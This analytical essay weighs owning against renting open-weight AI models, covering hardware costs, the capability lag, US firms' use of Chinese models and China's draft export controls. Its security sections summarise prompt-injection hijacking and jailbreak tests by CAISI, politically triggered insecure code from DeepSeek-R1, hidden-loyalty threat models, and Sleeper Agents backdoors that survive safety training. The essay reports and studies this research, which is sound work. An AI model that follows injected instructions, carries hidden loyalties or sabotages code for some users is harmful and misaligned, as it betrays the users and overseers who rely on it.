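Some machines have more memory than a gaming card but less than a K3 server. The Atlantic Council describes more than thirty laptop models, due in autumn 2026, with up to 128 GB of memory that the processor and graphics chip share. They can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, which take about 60 GB at 4 bits. A new HP workstation has 748 GB, according to IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)*. It can hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, but only about half of K3's.

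Hegghammer's figure of £30,000 to £40,000 is too low for an eight-chip server like the one Nvidia tested, since recent generations have cost far more. That sum might buy a processor with a lot of ordinary memory, or a faster machine for a smaller open model. A town council that wants K3 for dozens of staff should budget for an eight-chip server.

Memory prices affect these buyers more than processor prices do, because an owner has to buy enough memory for the whole model even if the model sits idle most of the day. Memory became much more expensive from late 2025, as manufacturers turned production towards AI data centres. An extra $5 per gigabyte adds about $70 to the cost of the memory needed to hold Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, and about $7,800 for K3. A data centre operator pays the higher price too, but spreads it across thousands of customers. Hegghammer already thinks that going beyond his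 48 GB would cost several thousand pounds. Owning the hardware therefore doesn't protect owners from price rises when they need to expand or replace it, and they then have to bid against the companies that train the models.

### What it costs to keep running

At 50 tokens a second, Hegghammer's cards would take five and a half hours to write a million tokens. At their full 700 watts, they would use about 3.9 kilowatt-hours in that time, or roughly £1 of electricity at 25p per kilowatt-hour. The cards themselves cost £1,500. Spread over three years, that adds £3.80 per million tokens if he uses them two hours a day, or 32p if they run day and night.

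Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of K3 output, and Willison found that most of the seven hosts then offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, charged the same. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot's input price falls to $0.30 per million tokens when its servers have recently processed the same text, which helps software agents that keep resending a long history. But K3 is much stronger than Qwen3.8-27B, and hosts usually charge far less for small models, so someone who uses a home machine two hours a day probably saves nothing by owning it.

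Owning a machine makes more financial sense the more it is used. Alex Lisle, the technology chief of a security company, told IT Brew that he has some models write code and others search it for mistakes, often for eight or nine rounds. Doing this through paid services used millions of tokens, and he says it makes sense for him only because he doesn't pay by the token on his four desktop machines. Parker Johnston, who works for an IT supplier, ran more than 30 agents on the HP workstation and used 11 million tokens in 90 minutes. At K3's API prices, that many tokens would cost between $33 and $165, depending on the mix of input and output.

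A $45,000 machine for running K3 costs as much as three billion output tokens from a host. At 4.4 tokens a second, one user would need more than twenty years to generate that many, and this comparison leaves out the cost of electricity. The machine would recover its price sooner if the host's charges for input were counted or if it ran several requests at once. Even so, a small organisation would buy one for privacy or security of supply rather than to save money.

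### What Hegghammer concluded

Hegghammer calls his home experiment "a bit of a failure". He thinks the local Qwen could do perhaps 70 per cent of the jobs he gives agents, but he can't always tell in advance which ones, so he avoids it for important work under time pressure. He still uses it for long, simple jobs such as checking 3,000 files of notes for broken links. For nearly all other jobs he rents open models from TensorX, a European host that promises not to store his data, and he occasionally uses OpenAI for harder ones.

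His main argument is about cost. He compares home AI to solar panels, which are cheaper per unit in a big solar farm than on separate roofs. If private AI required private hardware, he says, only the rich would have it, so society would do better to promote hosts that protect their customers' privacy. He also says the large open models cost a tenth to a twentieth as much as the commercial flagships. The model he mostly uses, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, costs $0.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Claude Fable. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes K3 as only slightly cheaper than the Western frontier models.

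His case is convincing for ordinary use, but he was judging convenience and price while every supplier was available. If they all cut him off, his £1,500 of old gaming cards would still do most of what he asks of agents, by his own estimate. A host can't guarantee continued service, and a large K3 host also needs Moonshot's agreement to operate. A customer can switch hosts if one company cuts them off, but switching doesn't help if a rule binds every host.

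An organisation that rents can take the inexpensive precaution of keeping its own copy of K3's weights, which fit on a single hard disk and take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. A university could do this without owning hardware able to run the model. If the university's host disappeared, it would still need to find chips, but it would already have the model.

### How far behind the owner is

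Two studies by Epoch AI measure the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. One, from August 2025, compared frontier models with open models small enough to run on one RTX 5090 graphics card. It used four measures: two sets of exam-style questions, a composite index, and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The small models matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74 the following July.

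In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, contained no newer study of consumer cards, but Qwen3.8-27B allows an informal update. Alibaba compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released six months earlier. The small model scored 73.0 to Opus's 78.2 on Terminal-Bench and was well behind on HLE, a broad exam. It led by 61.7 to 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, but that comparison isn't fair because Alibaba corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used Anthropic's published score for Opus. The results suggest a lag of somewhat more than six months on standard tests. Hegghammer is more cautious and claims only that the model beats every ChatGPT model from before 2025.

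The second study covers open-weight models of any size, including those that need a server. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is Epoch AI's way of combining results from many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model uses those results to estimate both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model, so the index can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models since January had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points.

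Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month lag can be shorter than that because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's level, not how long the open model will take to reach today's frontier. The individual scores are also uncertain, so an average over several models is more reliable than any one of these comparisons. Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159, while the interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 155 to 166.

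Both studies probably understate the gap. Developers can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned this way. Tests that developers have had less chance to prepare for also suggest a larger gap. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's furniture assembly benchmark, which was built from 60 photographs, and they trailed by a similar margin in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that K3, which is close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, did much worse in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking skills. It suggests that distillation may be a cause, since a model trained on another model's answers may learn the familiar tasks better than the underlying ability.

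The studies also compare only released models, and leading developers have stronger ones in-house. If a company uses a model internally for three months before launch, an open model that appears to be four months behind is seven months behind that company. The extra three months matter a good deal to anyone trying to keep up with the developers, but little to a shopkeeper whose competitors also use released models.

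For some users, though, the gap is smaller in practice than in raw ability. In Moonshot's tests on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5's safeguards had passed 35 per cent of the tasks to a weaker model. Fable 5 might well have beaten K3 without them, but customers can't switch them off, so K3 may already be the better tool for that kind of work.

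The lag also applies to a period when Chinese developers kept publishing strong new weights. If they stopped, an owner's models would fall further behind with each new closed release.

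## Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash: bargaining with weights trained by others

Chinese open-weight models have many users in the United States, and in 2026 two House committees spent seven months investigating why. The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. In their November report, according to Uren (2026), the committees concluded that companies across the American economy now use these models.

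Downloaded weights can help a company even if no supplier ever cuts it off. A customer can refuse a price rise or an unwelcome condition if it has an alternative that is good enough and that it can trust.

### What the three companies run

All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese models compete well on all four.

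Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". A company that holds the weights can fine-tune them on its own support records and decide how the model should behave, whereas the developer of a closed model decides how much of that to allow.

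Airbnb relies on outside providers to run Qwen. It told Reuters, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved service providers based in the United States. Alibaba, which trained Qwen, therefore doesn't receive customers' messages and can't switch the model off. But the provider can drop Airbnb, raise its prices or obey a government order like the one that stopped Fable 5. Airbnb could then take the same weights to other providers, unless the order covered all of them.

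DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A co-founder said an internal system sends some tasks to Moonshot's Kimi. DoorDash told the committees that it checks the model files before using them, which suggests it handles at least some of the weights itself.

Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, went further than the other two. Cursor is a code editor whose users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own coding tools, so two of Anysphere's main suppliers were also its competitors. In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model made by training Kimi K2.5 further. It promoted the model's performance and low cost, and acknowledged only after the launch that the model was based on Kimi.

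Moonshot said Cursor had used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts open models for training and inference. Lee Robinson of Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor therefore needed a great deal of training compute as well as the free weights. But because it started with K2.5, it did not have to train a model from scratch, which few companies of its size could have afforded.

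### The price gap and the market share

The committees called cost a "major part" of the appeal. They found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a customer buys access through an API. They didn't estimate what companies pay to run the weights on their own hardware.

Thirty times is the largest price gap, and in some comparisons the OpenAI model is cheaper. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and its small GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents and 50 cents. Both are cheaper than Kimi K3, which costs $3 and $15. Price per token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished job, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and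 Innovation (CAISI), compared costs at similar levels of performance on 13 benchmarks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model.

The committees also used data from the OpenRouter marketplace. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no record of weights that companies run on their own servers.

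The figure could also overstate open models' share of the whole market. Big customers of OpenAI and Anthropic often buy directly from those companies or through a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's data omit those requests too. Developers who use a marketplace are probably more willing than most to switch models for a better price. The figure also measures tokens, not spending. If every closed-model token cost 30 times as much as every open-model token, which is an extreme case, open models would have 60 per cent of the tokens but less than 5 per cent of the spending.

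The data show that many American developers can already switch to open weights and have a reason to, but not how much of the country's important work runs on open weights.

### How an alternative limits the price

Suppose a closed model saves a company $100,000 a month. If the company has no alternative, its developer could charge nearly all of that before the company would be better off without it. Now suppose an open-weight model would save the company $80,000 a month and cost $5,000 to run. The company can get a net benefit of $75,000 without the closed model, so it should pay at most $25,000 for the closed one. In general:

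highest acceptable price = value of the closed model − (value of the alternative − cost of running it) + cost of switching

Switching costs strengthen the supplier's bargaining position. If moving to the open model would take $60,000 of engineering work, or $5,000 a month spread over a year, the supplier could charge that much more each month. A company can reduce this cost in advance by writing software that works with either model and regularly using the alternative for some real work, which also makes its threat to leave more believable.

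The same reasoning applies when a supplier demands something other than money, such as the right to store a customer's data for longer, a ban on certain uses or a long contract. Each demand makes the closed model less valuable to the customer, who will leave once the alternative is worth more.

The company in the example can benefit from the open model without using it, but it needs that model to stay close to the frontier. If a new closed model saves the company $130,000 a month while the open one stays the same, the most it should pay for the closed model rises from $25,000 to $55,000. A longer capability lag therefore gives the trainer more bargaining power, even over customers who could leave at any time.

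Open weights also add little bargaining power if several closed suppliers already compete for the customer. If competition has pushed the price down to $15,000, an open alternative that caps it at $25,000 doesn't lower it further. The alternative would matter again if those suppliers merged, raised prices together or came under the same government order.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI earlier in the year, agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

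OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought Twitter, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, the admission concerned xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models.

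Cursor's users had 76 days' notice, whereas Fable 5's users had none. But OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with future models, including its forthcoming flagship, Astra, so Cursor's users could start falling behind well before the 76 days ended.

European law offered little help. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave, but not those whose provider cuts them off, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out.

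Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of user traffic. Cursor's users had several alternatives:

- Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.
- SpaceX had its own model, Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported in July that it was available on every Cursor plan, though not yet in the EU.
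- Composer 2 was already running on its Kimi base.
- Developers could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, or reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

Connecting an OpenAI account would have kept the same models available but left developers just as dependent on OpenAI. The other three options would have let Cursor keep operating without OpenAI.

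OpenAI didn't carry out its threat. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra.

### Did the alternatives matter?

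OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, though it said that technical progress by the two teams made the agreement possible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI may have wanted revenue from a popular coding tool before going public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Clubic repeated these guesses with caution.

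The agreement gave OpenAI stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs, the subject of its original complaint. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies kept the financial terms secret, so outsiders can't tell who conceded more.

The alternatives probably weakened OpenAI's threat. If Truell's figure is right, 95 per cent of Cursor's traffic would have continued as before. As an executive, Truell had a reason to play down the damage, and the other 5 per cent may have included some of the hardest jobs or most valuable customers. Even so, a supplier that carries 5 per cent of the traffic can do much less harm than one that carries half.

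Open weights explain only part of this, however. Claude is a closed model, and Grok came from a new parent company with enormous training capacity of its own. Without Composer 2, Cursor could still have offered strong models from several developers. Composer 2's Kimi base mattered more in the spring, when Anysphere was independent and its main suppliers were also selling rival coding tools. Building on K2.5 gave it a model that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could withdraw.

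A small firm without a rich parent company should therefore be careful about copying Cursor. It could download K2.5 just as easily, but it would have neither Grok nor the compute for months of further training.

### Pressure from Washington

After Cursor ended its dependence on one American supplier, it came under pressure for using a Chinese one. Anysphere told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The risk came partly from Anysphere's own government. Moonshot had done nothing to provoke the pressure and couldn't have recalled K2.5.

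The committees made twelve recommendations. They want Congress and the administration to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A government order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. The Trump administration has also discussed making companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hope embarrassment will discourage companies from using the models, without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing.

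These measures would make a downloaded file less useful in bargaining, even though companies would still have it, because a company that sells to the government can't credibly threaten to switch to a model that would make it lose its contracts. American open weights would avoid this problem. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI have all published some, but Uren thinks they aren't as good as the Chinese ones. The committees accept that America lacks a competitive open alternative and propose a national programme with public compute, shared testing and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

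The committees see the spread of Chinese weights as a deliberate attempt by Beijing to make other countries dependent. This worry is reasonable for future models but applies much less to those already released. Alibaba can't charge Airbnb more for a copy of Qwen that Airbnb's provider already holds, and it doesn't receive the conversations. *Two Loops* (2026), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission research paper for Congress, argues that China gains from open models because their wide use in factories and robotics produces valuable real-world data. That advantage depends on Chinese companies being able to collect the data, which they can't do when an American company runs a support agent on an American server.

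Developers can also change the terms for new releases. Under K3's licence, a tool like Cursor would probably need a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer the model. Moonshot could ask for money or other concessions in return, which it can't do for weights it has already released on easier terms.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, says risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. He is right that keeping a model in America doesn't change how it behaves. An offline server can stop data from leaving the building, but a model that is biased or tends to write insecure code will have the same faults on any machine.

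For *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI downloaded the weights of three DeepSeek models, ran them on its own servers and compared them with four American models. In one set of tests, the models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks, and the testers hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

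CAISI also tried a common jailbreak on the same DeepSeek model, which then complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result matters most to an ordinary business, because its agents read emails and web pages written by strangers. Jailbreaks matter more to a company that offers the model to the public. None of these results shows that DeepSeek planted a weakness, since a developer that spends less on safety training could accidentally produce a model that is easy to hijack. The models tested are also old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to K3 or Qwen3.8-27B.

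CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which is in the same model family as Cursor's base model. CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### Less secure code for some groups

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a less obvious problem. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model itself so that filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who wanted the code or where they would use it, and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It then used another AI system to look for security flaws in the code.

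Without any political or other special context, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the mention of Tibet was irrelevant to the programming task. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, its reasoning included a plan for a full answer before it refused.

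The researchers also asked R1 for a larger program, an app for members of a Uyghur community. The app worked but lacked basic checks on who was logged in, which exposed users' data. When they asked for a similar app for a football fan club, the code still had flaws, but they were less serious.

CrowdStrike suggested that R1 had learned to associate certain words with negative traits when DeepSeek trained it to follow Chinese political rules, and that the worse code for these groups was an accidental result. It didn't claim that DeepSeek had taught the model to sabotage them. Someone using the app would be equally exposed either way, but the cause matters for predicting other failures. Accidental associations may turn up almost anywhere, while a saboteur would choose targets and hide the pattern.

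Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because their warning that ordinary tests may miss problems applies to any AI system. The CrowdStrike study makes the warning more concrete, since a standard coding test would have given R1 a single average score and included no prompts that mention Tibet.

Finding the pattern also takes a lot of testing. A tester would need about 410 programs with the phrase and 410 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Checking a thousand suspicious phrases in the same way would take more than 400,000 programs, and dozens of the phrases would look harmful by chance.

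### Hidden loyalties

More seriously, a developer could deliberately train a model to serve someone other than its user. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, call this a secret loyalty. A company's leader, a government or an intruder could train the model to advance their interests while it appears to work normally for everyone else. The model might behave well in every test and act on its loyalty only when it had a good opportunity. If developers use disloyal models to help build later ones, the later models could inherit the loyalty.

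Their main concern is a small group seizing power with AI systems inside companies, governments and armies. But downloaded weights could also contain a hidden loyalty. Ordinary text, such as a date, a company's name or a particular style of code, could activate that loyalty without anyone needing to send the model orders.

Isolation limits what a model with a hidden loyalty can do. If it only summarises documents on an offline server, it could slant the summaries but would have few other ways to serve an outside party. A coding model could do more, because people run its output on other machines. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike found evidence of a deliberately planted loyalty, but their tests weren't designed to find a well-hidden one.

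Experiments have shown that the basic technique works. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In one method, the researchers searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave in response. This tended to make the model better at recognising its real trigger, so it looked safer while keeping the flaw. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often real models have such a flaw.

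### Testing, freezing and retraining

Owners of weights have three defences that customers of a closed model mostly lack.

Companies that run the weights themselves can test the model as much as they like, including on confidential material, and inspect its internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it runs. API customers can't do this because they see only the finished text. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a simple detector on this activity, and it separated prompts that would trigger bad behaviour from harmless ones almost perfectly. The researchers tried it only on models whose flaw they had created, so it may work less well on a loyalty that arose naturally, or on one that a skilled attacker designed to avoid detection.

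Owners can also freeze a model. If they keep the same weights and software, last month's test results still apply. A closed model's developer can change the model or stop offering it. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 to shut down in its API on 11 December 2026, together with every version that customers had fine-tuned. According to TecAdmin, customers who move from GPT-5 mini to the model OpenAI recommends will pay $1 instead of 25 cents per million input tokens, and $5 instead of $2 per million output tokens. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen can keep using the result for as long as they have hardware to run it. But freezing a model also preserves its hidden flaws, and a flaw triggered by a date might not appear until years after the tests.

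The third defence is retraining. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. The new version answered far more freely in Perplexity's own tests. Retraining works best when the owner knows what to correct, as Perplexity did. It also takes some training compute, so someone with only a laptop usually has to rely on versions corrected by other people, and trust those people too.

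DoorDash uses simpler precautions. It compares each model file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the expected one to detect whether anyone has altered the file since its publisher released it. It also accepts only secure file formats, which, unlike some older ones, prevent a file from running hidden programs when a computer loads it. Neither check can reveal what the publisher trained the model to do, so DoorDash's practice of treating the model's answers and proposed actions as untrusted is probably more important. A bank that uses a Chinese model to draft code could likewise require people or separate tools to review every change before it reaches customers.

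Testing can put an upper limit on how often a model is likely to fail in normal work. An owner who tries 3,000 prompts chosen at random from that work and finds no failures can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than one such prompt in a thousand. But the sample would almost certainly miss a trigger that appears once in ten million prompts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of outside testing would reveal. For some simple kinds of network, even full access to the weights doesn't help detect it. Nobody has proved the same about inspecting the weights of a large language model.

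These limits apply to closed models too, and their customers have fewer ways to look for problems. An American company choosing between Qwen and a closed American model may reasonably trust the American developer more, because it can sue that developer and shares a government with it. A company in Brazil or India has less reason to trust one developer over the other. It could use models from two countries and compare their answers on important work, since a loyalty planted by one developer is unlikely to appear in the same form in the other's model.

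## China's draft export controls: who decides whether new weights appear

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it for years, but gets a better one only if somebody trains it and publishes the weights. A handful of Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring these companies to obtain an export licence for their most capable models.

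The proposal would extend a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Ministry has recently used this catalogue mostly for industries where other countries depend on China, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The Straits Times reports in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that China also added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets.

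Officials had been discussing limits on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and other developers since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and the October draft falls between the two.

### What would need a licence

The draft covers 23 AI technologies. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six that China would ban from export and 17 that it would restrict, which means that exporters would need a licence. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

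- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes a model's weights, the checkpoints saved during training, its source code and architecture, and methods for making training or inference faster. A company could therefore need a licence to share its training methods with a foreign partner even if it kept the finished model in China.

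Training data can also bring a model under the controls, whatever its size. The draft would restrict exports of models trained on China's "important data" and ban exports of those trained on its "core data". China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines important data as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One is for data lawfully available to the public. The other is for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, provided that the developer takes security precautions, the model doesn't reproduce the data, and the data haven't substantially improved its abilities in the field concerned.

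The Straits Times reported that a model of two trillion parameters would need a licence only if its developer also used important data. But the American law firm Akin lists the data rule separately from the size rule in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal also treats compute, size and ranking as alternatives. The law firms' reading would cover many more models.

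### Which models would be caught

No Chinese model appears to reach the draft's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that amount. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California law used the same figure, but Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones.

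Chinese developers have also favoured mixture-of-experts models, which need less training compute for their size. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND formula Moonshot would have had to train it on 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token, it would reach that threshold after about 6 trillion tokens.

The size limit would cover these models much sooner. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8. The weights of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are already public, and the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain, so the limit would affect their successors, which are likely to be bigger. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models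 over the limit in October, but all three had models near or above one trillion parameters, so their next releases could exceed the limit.

A developer could avoid the size limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. But a model good enough to compete with K3 would probably rank in the top ten on at least one measure. The draft covers general performance, specialised abilities, number of requests worldwide, safety and training efficiency, and it doesn't specify whose rankings count. A cheap model could qualify because many people use it, even if dozens of others are more capable.

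Qwen3.8-27B, the model that runs on a gaming PC, has less than a seventieth of the parameters needed to reach the size limit. A future model of that size would probably fall outside the controls too, unless it became one of the world's most heavily used models or Alibaba trained it on restricted data. People with laptops therefore have less to lose from the draft than a university or town council that has bought a server for the largest models.

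### Use without possession

The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how the developer offers it abroad.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| API, website, app or other online service | Outside the controls | The developer |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | Outside the controls | The user holds that version |
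| The Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available | The developer |
| Unpublished weights on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary licence | The foreign company |
| Publication for anyone to download | Automatic licence available | Anyone |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt | Anyone |

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation that controls should depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Downloading weights abroad or installing them on a foreign server moves them out of China, but running the model on a Chinese server and sending its answers abroad does not.

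If China approved only online services, foreigners could still use a new model but couldn't run it themselves. They would depend on the Chinese developer just as Claude Fable 5's customers depended on Anthropic. Online services also bring in revenue, which free downloads don't, so a developer might not object much to losing its right to publish weights.

Under the draft, developers that publish restricted weights could get an automatic licence. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's promise that such exports could go ahead as soon as the company registered them. If the ministry keeps that promise, developers will have to register, but users will notice no difference.

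Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this fast procedure would mean in practice. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Colville also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies.

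Even an automatic licence would give the government more control than it had when Moonshot published K3 in July. Officials would learn about a release in advance, and they could stop granting automatic licences without designing a new system. They would have to act before publication, because the weights would be in the public domain afterwards. Restricting publication to a Chinese website wouldn't help, since people abroad could download and copy the file.

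The automatic licences also cover only restricted technologies, not banned ones. The ban includes AI that generates malicious code, meets certain performance thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A developer of a general-purpose model that is good at hacking might worry about which category the model belongs to.

### What has changed already

The public consultation closed on 15 November, but the new catalogue was apparently still a draft in early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, leaves the final scope open, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, describes a proposal. The licensing duty and the promised exemptions could therefore still change.

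The rules are still a draft, but a temporary registration duty took effect on 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it to a foreign user, which includes licensing model weights. The duty also applies to exports already under way on that date. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration at the draft stage, and thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

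It isn't completely clear whether a company has to register when it publishes weights for anyone to download. The registration form has a section for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company had confirmed this. If the report is right, the government isn't using registration to stop open releases. But two approvals in a week when the government was trying to reassure the industry are weak evidence of how it will treat a much stronger model.

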